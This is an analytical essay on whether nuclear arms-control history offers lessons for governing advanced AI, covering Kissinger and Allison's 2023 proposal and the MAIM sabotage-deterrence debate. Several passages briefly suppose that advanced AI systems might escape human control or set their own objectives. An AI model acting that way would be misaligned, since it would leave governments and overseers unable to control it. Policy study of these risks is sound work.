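# Nuclear arms-control analogies in foreign-affairs commentary on advanced AI

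## The Cold War instruments that commentators borrow

Nuclear arms control is the set of limits, formal or tacit, that the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, placed on their nuclear weapons and their use. Writers on foreign affairs now apply this history to advanced artificial intelligence (AI), especially the rivalry over it between the United States and China. Some want negotiated limits on AI, while others want an emergency hotline between governments, regular talks between scientists from rival countries, or controls that keep the most dangerous systems from spreading to more states and to terrorists. The best-known version of the argument is *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), an essay by the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison. Scholars also make the comparison, and Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy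 in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI.

"Advanced AI" covers frontier models, which are the most capable AI models at a given time, and the stronger systems that may follow them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with human-level cognitive abilities, and superintelligence means AI that far surpasses humans in nearly all fields. Private companies build most of these models. Kissinger and Allison listed Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI in the United States, and Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba in China. Training a frontier model takes specialised researchers and a great deal of processing power, or compute. Kissinger and Allison wrote of two AI superpowers because they judged in 2023 that only the United States and China had the people, research institutes and computing capacity for the most sophisticated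 models, although China lagged in making advanced chips. Perry World House (2026), a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, also treats China as a global leader in AI alongside the United States.

### From the Baruch Plan to START

The first proposal for controlling the atomic bomb went further than any later one. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, a committee under Dean Acheson, the undersecretary of state, concluded that a new United Nations body should own all atomic weapons. Washington would give this body its bombs and share its atomic secrets, and every country would agree not to build its own weapons. President Harry Truman sent the financier Bernard Baruch to negotiate this at the UN. Acheson's group had left out enforcement to avoid signalling mistrust of Moscow, but Baruch, according to the account published by OSTI, the US Department of Energy's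 information office, demanded "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, with no Security Council veto. He presented the Baruch Plan on 14 June 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected it. According to Atomic Archive's *The Beginnings of the Cold War*, the Soviet Union objected that the plan would have stopped its programme while leaving the United States far ahead until the parties had settled the details. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

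For the next thirteen years the two powers built weapons with few restraints. Then, in October 1962, American reconnaissance aircraft found Soviet missile bases under construction in Cuba. According to *U.S.-Russia Nuclear Arms Control*, a Council on Foreign Relations timeline by Masters and Baumgartner, the thirteen-day standoff ended with Moscow withdrawing the missiles and Washington promising publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to remove its own missiles from Turkey. US intelligence had estimated that even after a successful American first strike, Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans. *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962*, by the State Department's Office of the Historian, records miscalculation and miscommunication on both sides.

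Messages between Washington and Moscow had also travelled slowly during the crisis, so in 1963 the two governments set up the hotline, a direct communication link for use in a crisis. In August of that year they and the United Kingdom signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Public fear of radioactive fallout had helped bring about the treaty. France, which already had the bomb, and China, which tested one in 1964, did not join.

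Once five countries had nuclear weapons, the superpowers tried to keep a sixth from acquiring them. The Treaty on the Nonproliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), first signed in July 1968, bound states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them, and the states that had them agreed to pursue disarmament. Nonproliferation in this sense means keeping a dangerous capability from spreading to more states or groups. It does not limit the capability of those who already have it.

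The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which opened in November 1969, introduced ceilings on nuclear arms. By then each superpower could absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker, a condition strategists called mutual assured destruction (MAD). The talks produced two agreements in May 1972. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I (Interim Agreement)* (2022) describes one of them, SALT I, as a freeze. It held the number of land-based and submarine-launched long-range missiles at existing levels for five years but did not cover bombers or warheads.

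The other agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, restricted defences. A country with a good missile shield might think it could strike first and then stop whatever the victim had left to fire back. The victim, knowing this, would have a reason to fire early in a crisis. Kissinger and Allison use the strategists' term for this, "crisis instability". So the two governments capped their interceptors at 200 each, later 100, and in effect agreed to stay exposed to each other's missiles.

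The SALT II treaty followed in 1979, but President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to stop considering it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. EBSCO, a reference publisher, notes that both countries largely kept to the treaty's terms anyway.

Actual reductions began with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between about 300 and 3,400 miles, and to let each other's inspectors watch the destruction. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 reduced the long-range arsenals. Each side had more than ten thousand deployed warheads in 1990 and promised to cut that number to well below six thousand by 2009. New START replaced START in 2010 and set even lower limits.

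### What the agreements were for

The Cold War agreements that people often group together as "arms control" served different purposes, and a government could have some without the others.

Some of these instruments were meant to prevent accidents. The hotline is a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting capabilities. Other examples are advance notice of missile tests and the nuclear risk reduction centres that the United States and Russia staff around the clock. On 11 September 2001, American officials used theirs to assure the Kremlin that US forces had gone on alert for defensive reasons, as the European Council on Foreign Relations recounts in *From declaration to feasibility* (2026). Governments also took precautions at home, such as electronic locks that keep a warhead inert without the right code.

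SALT, the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and START limited arsenals. The NPT aimed to stop the spread of weapons. The test ban is harder to classify because, although it restricted what the nuclear powers could do with their weapons, much of its public appeal came from the promise of cleaner air.

Verification, or checking that the other parties keep an agreement, supported the limits. For most of the Cold War it meant satellites and other intelligence collection, which diplomats call "national technical means", and the two powers agreed informally not to interfere with each other's surveillance. The INF Treaty added comprehensive checks, including on-site inspections, and New START combined inspections with regular exchanges of data. States can sometimes detect violations without inspections. The American judgement that Russia may briefly have exceeded its warhead limit in 2024 rested on national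 technical means, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026).

In practice, governments can pursue one of these purposes without the others. The last treaty ceiling on American and Russian long-range weapons lapsed in 2026, yet the two countries still carry out a range of the accident-prevention measures they negotiated during the Cold War. The European Council on Foreign Relations counts barely any such measures between Washington and Beijing, and China has never joined an agreement limiting strategic nuclear arms. A columnist who calls for "arms control for AI" could therefore mean a telephone hotline, a cap on what companies may train, or a ban on exporting chips. These proposals would require very different things of governments and need separate arguments.

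### The nuclear treaties in 2026

The arms-control system that commentators hold up as a model is in poor condition. New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed launchers. Russia suspended its participation in early 2023 over American support for Ukraine and stopped sending data, and the United States responded in kind. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. President Vladimir Putin had offered to observe the central limits for one more year, without verification, but President Donald Trump did not take up the offer.

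The Federation of American Scientists describes the result as the first time since 1972 without a treaty-bound cap on strategic nuclear weapons. This slightly oversimplifies the history, since SALT I ran for only five years and the limits of the early 1980s rested on an unratified treaty that both sides chose to respect. Without a cap, both countries could nearly double their deployed arsenals by loading every missile and bomber to its maximum, though the Federation thinks this highly unlikely. Meanwhile, China has nearly tripled its stockpile since 2020, to the low 600s, according to US Defense Department estimates cited by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (2026).

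Unlike New START, the NPT is still in force, and its 191 parties meet every five years to review it. The conference of May 2026 was the third in a row to end without consensus. The United Nations reported in *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) that disagreement over Iran's nuclear programme blocked the last attempts at a common text. The parties will meet again in 2031.

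In November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. They set out no steps towards limiting their arsenals, as the Arms Control Association reported in *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Daryl Kimball, the association's director, called the promise "useful but woefully insufficient" in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). He pointed out that the five recognised nuclear powers have held a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament.

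This suggests that the Cold War agreements depended on Washington and Moscow mostly keeping nuclear talks apart from their other quarrels, an approach specialists call compartmentalisation. It doesn't prove that the agreements failed while they were in force. SALT II shows that the separation was never complete. Russia now rejects it openly, and China suspended its own nuclear talks with the United States in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan. Anyone who proposes AI talks between these governments has to reckon with their habit of linking talks to other disputes. Perry World House also doubts that a model designed for two superpowers can be adapted for three nuclear peers, but this objection has less force for AI, where most commentators see two leading countries.

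### When an argument from analogy holds

An argument from analogy has roughly this form: an instrument worked in one case because of certain features, a second case shares those features, so the instrument should work there too. The argument fails if the second case lacks those features, however many others the two cases share.

The ceiling on missile launchers worked in part because launchers are large physical objects that each side could count from space. A trained AI model consists of its weights, which are numbers set during training, and anyone who holds the file can copy it. If a treaty allowed each country fifty frontier models, neither side could count the other's in the same way. Kissinger and Allison recognize this difficulty, and write that constraints emerged where each side could verify what the other was doing. A hotline avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on counting.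 It needs two governments that fear misreading each other and officials who will answer the phone.

Listing differences, as critics of the comparison tend to do, is not enough, because how much a difference matters depends on the proposal. Critics point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, used across most of the economy, as electricity is. That is a stronger claim than dual use, which means only that something has both civilian and military applications and is also true of nuclear technology. AI's wide use is a strong objection to a ban on AI, but hardly an objection at all to giving notice of a dangerous accident.

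It is harder to tell which features of these agreements made them succeed. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz summarises, compare the Baruch Plan with the NPT. They argue that Moscow refused the Baruch Plan because it looked like a device for preserving American dominance, and that the superpowers could agree on the NPT only when both were vulnerable and both stood to gain from stopping other countries getting nuclear weapons. If that is right, rivals will probably reject an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. The account is plausible, but there was only one Cold War, so nobody can test what would have happened without a given agreement, such as the ABM Treaty. Several scholars in Hatz's review acknowledge this. Claims about a specific mechanism, such as that the hotline addressed slow communication, are better supported than the general claim that arms control kept the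 peace, because nuclear deterrence might have kept it anyway.

The claim that AI is as dangerous as the bomb is also separate from the claim that we should control it as we controlled the bomb. The first can be true even if the second is false. In 1946 American and Soviet leaders had both seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, and they still could not agree on what to do about it. Conversely, a direct line between governments might be worth having even if AI turns out to be much less dangerous than nuclear weapons. According to Hatz, scholars often justify the comparison by the scale of the possible harm. That is a good reason to study the nuclear record, but it cannot show that a particular treaty would work.

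Hatz defends looser uses of the analogy. She argues that nuclear history gives writers a vocabulary for deterrence and stability and lets them learn from schemes that failed. It also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, since serious people once proposed to put every atomic bomb under international ownership. She is right that none of this requires AI and nuclear weapons to be closely alike. But these uses also claim less, since using the word "deterrence" doesn't show that anyone will be deterred.

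Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes about a separate subject with a similar name, the use of AI inside nuclear command systems, where software might distort the information leaders rely on or cut the time they have to decide. He wants the nuclear powers to commit formally to human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. That would be ordinary nuclear arms control applied to a new component, and the case for it does not depend on any likeness between AI and those weapons.

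## Kissinger's argument, from doubt in 2019 to the 2023 essay with Allison

Henry Kissinger helped negotiate SALT I as President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, and in his nineties he became the best-known advocate of arms control for AI. He came to the subject by accident. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology* (2021), he recalled trying to avoid a conference lecture on AI until Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, stood in the doorway and urged him to go back in. The speaker described a program that had taught itself the board game Go. Kissinger at first thought arms control for AI probably would not work, and he never fully answered those doubts.

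### The doubts of 2018 and 2019

In *How the Enlightenment Ends*, a 2018 essay for The Atlantic, Kissinger worried that AI would misread human instructions and change how people think, and that it might reach its goals without being able to explain how. He wanted a presidential commission of eminent thinkers to help develop a national vision, but he did not discuss arms control.

In February 2019, the columnist Thomas Friedman interviewed Kissinger at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and asked him whether his experience with nuclear weapons suggested a similar need to regulate AI. According to *Henry Kissinger speaks at College of Computing celebration* (2019), a report in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, Kissinger replied that arms control was a "theory of numbers", based on reducing how many weapons each country had. It required transparency, which he thought would be very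 hard to establish for AI. With AI, he said, "the other side's ignorance is one of your best weapons".

Later that year he developed the point with Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher in The Atlantic's *The Metamorphosis* (2019). They wrote that control becomes "elusive, if not impossible" if a country secretly uses AI simulations to work out new weapons and tactics. The country would benefit from its rivals' ignorance, and would lose that advantage in negotiations where each side has to disclose what it has. They therefore expected governments to hide more, and asked whether fear of the unknown would tempt some to strike first.

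This objection is more fundamental than the difficulty of counting software. A missile force deters only an enemy who knows about it, so each superpower had some reason to let the other see its launchers. But an enemy who learns of a secret way into his computers can repair the flaw, so a government with such a tool might refuse inspection even if inspectors could check perfectly. The objection is strong for weapons and hacking tools but much weaker for, say, the safety tests a company runs before it releases a chatbot.

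### The turn to dialogue, 2021 and 2022

By 2021 Kissinger was recommending limits anyway. *The Age of AI*, the book he wrote with Schmidt and Huttenlocher, called on major powers to "pursue their competition within a framework of verifiable limits", in a passage Gizmodo quoted. The book said rivals should start talking before a crisis and should know in general terms what the other side was doing. It opposed a halt by the United States and its allies and argued that this would leave the most formidable weapons to countries with less regard for democratic accountability.

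The book also raised a difficulty besides secrecy. AI systems can behave in ways their makers did not plan, so even the country that builds an AI weapon may not know exactly how powerful it is, and its negotiators can't declare what their government doesn't know. This makes "verifiable limits" harder to imagine, at least for limits on what a system can do rather than where a country may use it.

At the Council on Foreign Relations that December, Kissinger contrasted AI with nuclear technology, "which was large and could be counted". He recalled seminars at Harvard, MIT and Caltech where academics had developed ideas that later became part of arms control. He saw no similar effort on AI in the United States, and not even the start of one between the United States and China. Schmidt pointed out that the nuclear strategists had done their work after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and he wanted the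 conversation about AI to happen before a disaster. Schmidt's main concern was automatic weapons that could start a war because of a computer's mistake.

Kissinger then raised a problem with his own proposal. Warning a rival about a danger may teach it something it had not yet developed. He still thought both sides needed a baseline of shared information. He also described arms control differently than he had at MIT. He said the talks had let the two sides educate each other, and that by thinking through ways to evade an agreement they had discovered ways to prevent catastrophe. If he was right, talks can be useful even when the parties have no numbers to agree on.

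He made the proposal more concrete on 16 November 2022, in a video address to a forum at Washington National Cathedral. The Washington Post columnist David Ignatius, whose family the event honoured, reported his remarks in *Why Artificial Intelligence is Now a Primary Concern for Henry Kissinger*. Kissinger called AI the new frontier of arms control and said that without limits it would be "a mad race for some catastrophe". He suggested that President Joe Biden could tell Xi Jinping that the two of them could destroy the world by their decisions, that neither could gain a unilateral advantage, and that they should therefore agree not to fight a high-tech war against each other. Each government would then set up a small institution to inform its leader about the dangers, and the two institutions could keep in touch.

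This requires much less disclosure than SALT did, which is probably why Kissinger could propose it without having solved the transparency problem. The plan's weakest point is the claim that neither side can gain an advantage. Eleven months earlier, Schmidt had told the Council on Foreign Relations that the United States should want to be the first to have systems that set their own goals, so that no other country could use them against it. If a president believed Schmidt, he would have a reason to keep racing no matter what he told Xi.

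### The premises of the 2023 essay

Fortune (2023) reported that Kissinger told CBS in May 2023 he was trying to call attention to the importance of AI, as he had done for nuclear weapons. He and Allison published *The Path to AI Arms Control* in Foreign Affairs on 13 October, about six weeks before Kissinger died. They reason from four premises.

Kissinger and Allison begin by claiming that even deadly rivals can share interests. Washington and Moscow both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from other states and from terrorists, including terrorists on the other's territory. Both also wanted less fallout and fewer accidents. Some of this cooperation came before mutual assured destruction, while each side was still trying to get ahead, so Kissinger and Allison do not think rivals must reach a stalemate before they can cooperate. In *The National Insecurity of AI*, a follow-up written after an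 Aspen Strategy Group workshop, Allison (2024) explains the logic of nonproliferation more exactly. Each superpower would have preferred to be the only one with nuclear weapons. Once that was impossible, each preferred two nuclear powers to several, which gave them a common cause.

The history supports this premise well. In 1946 the United States still had its nuclear monopoly, the Soviet Union was determined to break it, and the two reached no agreement. The premise's use for AI depends on whether either government has given up on having a monopoly.

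Kissinger and Allison's next premise is that the unconstrained advance of AI could be catastrophic, for example by enabling small groups to make viruses that kill on a scale once possible only for great powers. They offer little evidence for it. They say that nobody can answer the main questions with confidence, and that they reached their conclusion after two years of discussions with technology leaders. A year later, Allison said more bluntly that no one knows how likely these risks are or what to do about them. The lack of evidence hardly matters for the essay's first recommendations, since a meeting between two presidents takes little effort and a modest chance of disaster would justify it, but mandatory rules for companies need a stronger case.

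Kissinger and Allison also argued that, with only two AI superpowers, there was what they called a narrow window to agree on guidelines. Agreement is easier with fewer parties, and other countries might catch up.

The last premise rules out more ambitious schemes. Kissinger and Allison name three: Elon Musk's demand for a six-month pause, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to abolish AI, and the psychologist Gary Marcus's call for control by a global governmental body. They think these repeat nuclear-era proposals that failed because leading states would have had to subordinate their sovereignty. According to Gyamba (2026), Kissinger already preferred realistic arms control to "utopian disarmament" before he entered the White House in 1969.

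The three schemes are less alike than this suggests. Unlike a six-month pause, abolition would bind every government permanently. The closest nuclear precedent for the pause is the informal moratorium on nuclear tests that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain observed from late 1958 until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. Its collapse makes it a weak argument for pauses, but it lasted almost three years and no government gave up any sovereignty to join it.

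### What the essay proposes and what it concedes

Kissinger and Allison's recommendations, roughly in the order they would happen, are:

- a private conversation between Biden and Xi about AI arms control, in which each would say how he assesses the risks, what his country is doing to prevent catastrophic applications, and how it stops its companies from exporting risks;
- an advisory group of American and Chinese AI scientists and others, on the model of Track II dialogue (talks between well-connected experts who do not formally represent their governments);
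- a US national commission of former leaders from business, Congress, the military and intelligence, which would propose mandatory safeguards, such as stress tests for extreme risks before a company releases a model;
- in the longer run, formal negotiations, starting with the countries that have advanced AI programmes, and an agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that inspects civilian nuclear facilities.

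The commission resembles the one Kissinger asked for in 2018, but it would write rules for companies as well as think about the future. Its model was the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt chaired and which reported in 2021.

Despite the essay's title, the meeting and the advisory group are closer to confidence-building measures than to arms control in the strict sense, because neither would limit anything. Biden and Xi did meet near San Francisco a month after publication, and their governments later held official talks on AI.

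In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and Allison write that the differences between AI and nuclear weapons are at least as significant as the similarities, and they describe three. First, governments led the development of nuclear technology, but private companies lead in AI, and companies weighing risks against rewards will give too little weight to national interests. Second, AI is digital and its deployment is hard to observe, unlike nuclear weapons, which were physical objects that the other side could count. Third, AI is moving too fast for long negotiations like those over nuclear arms control, which took decades. Kissinger and Allison want restraints before countries build AI into their security systems and before machines begin to set their own objectives, which some experts in 2023 expected within five years.

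These differences hardly impede a summit, because two presidents can discuss software in an afternoon without being able to count it. They are serious obstacles to the negotiations and the agency at the end of the list. Later sections compare each difference with what has happened since in negotiations between Washington and Beijing, research on verification, and governments' dealings with the companies.

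Kissinger and Allison also leave out the harder problem Kissinger raised in 2019, which is that governments will want their AI to be hard to observe. They say only that outsiders will find it hard to observe. Better inspection methods would help outsiders but do little about governments' desire for secrecy.

Kissinger and Allison partly answer the worry about teaching the adversary with the example of electronic locks on nuclear warheads. Allison explains that once the United States had such locks, it had an interest in the Soviet Union having an equivalent, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would hit Americans. A rival learns very little about building a better bomb from knowing how a lock works. The same is true of some AI precautions, such as methods of guarding a model's weights against theft, but a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more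 useful, including to an army. Kissinger's worry therefore applies only to some kinds of safety knowledge, and scientists would have to work out which before governments shared very much.

### Owning the technology and inspecting it

The essay seems to contradict itself when it dismisses Marcus's global body as a failed idea and then ends by recommending an international agency. The natural defence is that the two bodies would do different things. The Acheson plan of 1946 would have made a UN authority the sole possessor of atomic weapons. The IAEA, founded in 1957, has no weapons. States keep and run their own nuclear facilities, and IAEA inspectors check that they are not diverting nuclear material to bombs. Many governments have accepted inspection on these terms.

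This removes the contradiction only if Marcus wanted an international owner for AI. In The Economist in April 2023, he and Anka Reuel had called for a neutral, non-profit international agency that would bring governments, companies and others together to find governance and technical solutions. Such an agency would be less intrusive than an inspectorate. Kissinger and Allison describe his proposal as control by a global governmental body. The defence works if that description is accurate, but it is a harsh reading of his proposal.

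The larger problem with the IAEA model is that it would exempt the United States and China, the two countries the essay is about. Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons must accept the agency's inspections, while the five recognised nuclear powers let inspectors into some civilian facilities by choice and keep their arsenals outside the system. An AI agency built the same way might slow the spread of dangerous systems, but it would not limit either country. To inspect American and Chinese frontier laboratories, the agency would need powers that the superpowers never gave the IAEA over their weapons. The better precedent for that would be the INF Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other without an international agency.

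The distinction between an owner and an inspector makes Kissinger and Allison's position consistent. But it does not show that Washington or Beijing would accept inspection, and the essay's rule about sovereignty gives some reason to doubt that they would.

### Whether great powers ever forgo a technology

Kissinger and Allison support that rule by claiming that when a great power feared a competitor might use a new technology to threaten its survival, it has never "forgone developing that technology for itself". They add that even Britain and France, which were under American protection, built their own bombs. Allison repeated the sentence in 2024 to explain why the United States and China are competing for supremacy in AI.

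The most awkward case for this claim came from Kissinger's own time in office. On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and confine its research to defence. Kissinger, as national security adviser, had ordered the review behind the decision, and he signed the memorandum that put it into effect. Nixon did not wait for a treaty or a matching Soviet step. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention then banned developing or possessing such weapons, but it had no inspection system.

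The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The US government publicly raised its suspicions the following year, and the Soviet government blamed tainted meat. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted the truth in 1992.

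Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons doesn't contradict the claim if it is read strictly. The United States gave up weapons it had already developed rather than an untried technology. Nixon's advisers also thought the weapons were unpredictable and had little military use. American nuclear weapons could deter a biological attack, so the renunciation didn't leave the country's survival in Soviet hands.

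The claim is false if it means, more loosely, that great powers do not give up a dangerous class of weapon while a rival may be keeping it. The United States gave up such a weapon, and it did not restart its offensive programme in the 1980s, even when its own officials were accusing Moscow of cheating. The Soviet violations support Kissinger's caution, because they show that a promise without inspections can hide a huge breach for two decades. But they also show that a great power may keep to a renunciation despite a rival's breach if it has other means of defending itself.

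There are other partial exceptions. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* notes that the Hague Convention of 1899 prohibited poison gas, bombs dropped from balloons and expanding bullets. Those were bans on use, though, and both sides used gas in the First World War. The ABM Treaty, which Kissinger and Allison praise, is a better example because the United States and the Soviet Union gave up nationwide missile defences while continuing research.

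*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines arms control as agreements covering the research, development, production, fielding or use of a weapon, and most successful agreements have applied to the later stages. Kissinger and Allison's claim is therefore strong against Yudkowsky, because AI is valuable to economies and armies alike and no government has a substitute for it. The claim is weak against a ban on one application, such as letting software decide to launch a missile, because a country could accept that ban and still develop everything else.

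### Two powers and freely available models

The premise about two AI superpowers is still broadly right about who can train the very best models. It is less accurate about who can use models nearly as good, because some companies publish their models' weights, which anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify. These open-weight models have tended to trail the best closed ones by months rather than years, and many of the strongest come from China.

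Whether this matters depends on which danger a writer has in mind. Relative ability matters if the danger is one superpower dominating the other, since a model that trails the frontier won't give either country dominance. But if a small group might make a deadly virus, only the absolute level of ability matters. A capability that worries governments when two or three companies have it is no less worrying a few months later, when anyone can download a comparable model for free. Kissinger and Allison fear both dangers. Their two-power premise is sound for the rivalry, but it doesn't hold for the virus unless the two governments act before the weights are public.

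The nuclear duopoly was never complete either. France and China stayed out of the NPT until 1992, yet the treaty still slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. It could work without them because building a bomb remained hard for everyone else. But once a company publishes an AI model's weights, anyone can easily copy the model.

Washington and Beijing are still the right governments to start with, since most of the leading developers answer to one or the other. Together they could require tests before a model is published, but they cannot recall it once people have copied it. So the "narrow window" looks more like a few months that begin again with each new capability than a single period that closes when a third country catches up. That might be enough time for a fast agreement on testing, but it is far too short for negotiations like SALT.

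### Reception and later work

Columnists mostly welcomed Kissinger's warnings. In 2021 the Financial Times column *US and China must heed Kissinger's stark warnings* urged readers to separate his analysis from moral judgements of his Cold War record. In the interview behind the column, Kissinger likened the present to the years before 1914, when Britain and Germany knew too little about each other's aims. The columnist wrote that no spy plane could photograph China's AI. Noema's *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy* also drew the comparison with the First World War. Ignatius, who was also sympathetic, mentioned a practical obstacle that Kissinger left out of his imagined speech to Xi. China had long resisted nuclear arms control, and American officials said it would not discuss limits until it had caught up with the United States and Russia. If Beijing thinks the same way about AI, it has a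 reason to put off serious limits while it is behind.

Gizmodo was less respectful, calling Kissinger a "puppetmaster turned AI prophet" and finding it natural that a man who had helped shape one cold war should now be outlining another. The joke's sharper point is that people with long experience of one problem may see it everywhere. That doesn't settle whether the comparison is right, but it is a fair reason to check its features one by one.

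Kissinger's last book, *Genesis* (2024), written with Schmidt and the former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie, came out a year after his death. According to EDRM's *Henry Kissinger and His Last Book*, Schmidt has said that Kissinger led the writing and finished the last chapter in his final week. Coleman (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Hope, and the Human Spirit*, a review for the journal American Diplomacy, reports that Kissinger imagined a rules-based order like the nuclear nonproliferation treaties, but Schmidt and Mundie warned that AI was moving too quickly for such agreements to be easy to carry out. Their warning repeats the third concession in the 2023 essay. A review of *Genesis* on the forum LessWrong called it "a frustrating book" that nonetheless lent some authority to concerns about AI.

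*War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a related Foreign Affairs essay by the same three men, adds a condition to the whole argument. Shared norms should still give countries some stability as long as humans remain the main actors and use AI for advice. If AI systems become practically independent political and military actors, the old balance of power gives way to something unknown. The condition is serious because every Cold War agreement was a bargain between human leaders who feared for their countries.

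Allison has since become more pessimistic about what Washington can do at home. He still defends talks with China, arguing that the superpowers also began talking when neither understood the new technology. But he now says that the differences from the nuclear case are "more salient than the similarities", which concedes more than he did with Kissinger. He calls proposals to nationalise the leading AI companies "sheer fantasy", and without a major catastrophe he expects the government to limit AI no more successfully than it did social media. This undercuts the 2023 plan, which relied on a national commission to produce mandatory safeguards. If an American president cannot restrain American companies, he has little to offer Xi in exchange for Chinese restraint.

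Russia Matters' *AI in the Context of Great Power Competition* (2024) summarises a joint appearance by Schmidt and Allison at Harvard in November 2024. Both wanted an international ban on weapons that fire without a human decision, along with strict human control over AI that improves itself. The historical record best supports narrow limits on use like these. But they also described a race in which a lead of a few months could grow into a large one, and Allison warned that a country afraid of falling permanently behind might attack first. Two years earlier Kissinger had based his appeal to Xi on the opposite assumption, that neither side could gain an advantage. In 2025 Schmidt joined Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang in proposing that states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it.

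## Mutual vulnerability: do AI rivals have a reason to hold back?

Schmidt and his co-authors named their sabotage proposal mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD). Whether it could restrain rivals depends on how closely it copies the features that made MAD work.

### How mutual assured destruction worked

MAD rested on each side's second-strike capability. If the Soviet Union had launched a surprise attack on American missile bases, some American weapons, particularly those on submarines at sea, would have survived and could have destroyed Soviet cities. That loss would have outweighed anything the Soviet Union gained by attacking. The United States faced the same threat, so neither government had a good reason to strike first.

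Retaliation deters only an enemy who expects it, and by the 1970s both the United States and the Soviet Union expected it. Each could count most of the other's launchers and knew that it couldn't find all the submarines. Leaders also knew from Hiroshima and Nagasaki what a warhead would do to a city. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute quotes the strategist Bernard Brodie, who wrote in 1946 that the chief purpose of the armed forces had been to win wars and must now be to avert them.

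MAD restrained the use of nuclear weapons, but it left both sides free to build them, and they built tens of thousands. It also made waiting safe, because a president who received a doubtful warning of attack could hold fire and still retaliate from submarines if the warning proved true.

### What MAIM would threaten

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) starts from the claim that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all other states and might even find a way around their nuclear deterrents. It argues that no government could rely on a rival's promise not to use such power, so each would rather wreck the rival's project than let it succeed.

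They describe a series of escalating measures against a rival's AI project. A government might begin by spying on the project, then secretly corrupt a training run, and then openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's chips or power supply. If that failed, it could bomb the data centre.

The main trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research by themselves and each generation designs the next. In their reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) distinguish this from research in which AI only assists people. They fear a recursion because a small lead could quickly become a large one and because humans might lose control of the result.

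They argue that a rival should believe the threat because states have both the means and the motive to carry it out. Frontier projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is poor, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. States would have a motive, they think, because governments would see a rival's sole control of superintelligence as a threat to their own survival.

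Hendrycks and colleagues also want each side's projects to stay exposed to attack, much as the ABM Treaty left each side exposed to the other's missiles. Governments would avoid hardening their data centres in ways that looked like preparing to seek dominance, and would put them far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer civilians.

### The two arrangements compared

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney compare MAIM with MAD on seven conditions that made nuclear retaliation nearly certain, and they find that AI sabotage clearly meets none of them.

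| Condition | Nuclear attack | AI project and its sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| A clear line | A launch is unmistakable | Progress is gradual, with no obvious point at which to act |
| Visibility | The victim sees missiles coming | Rivals may miss a project or misjudge its power |
| Attribution | The victim knows who fired | An attacker can disguise its work |
| Surviving forces | Enough weapons survive to retaliate | Nobody knows whether the means to hit back would survive |
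| Reliable effect | Defences cannot stop the retaliation | Developers can rebuild, or train elsewhere |
| Control | A warhead stays inert until people launch it | An advanced AI system might escape control |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know all of this | Governments have not adopted the idea |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test. MAD is a threat to retaliate after an attack, whereas a state practising MAIM acts before the rival finishes its project, so it does not need weapons that survive a first strike. They say it does not need attribution either, because a developer who expects sabotage has a reason to hold back whether or not anyone can prove who did it. They cite American action against Iran's nuclear programme as a precedent.

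They are right about surviving forces but less convincing on attribution. The early steps on the escalation ladder are supposed to show the rival that another state objects. But if a training run fails for no clear reason, engineers may look for a bug, so the saboteur has to choose between staying hidden and sending a message.

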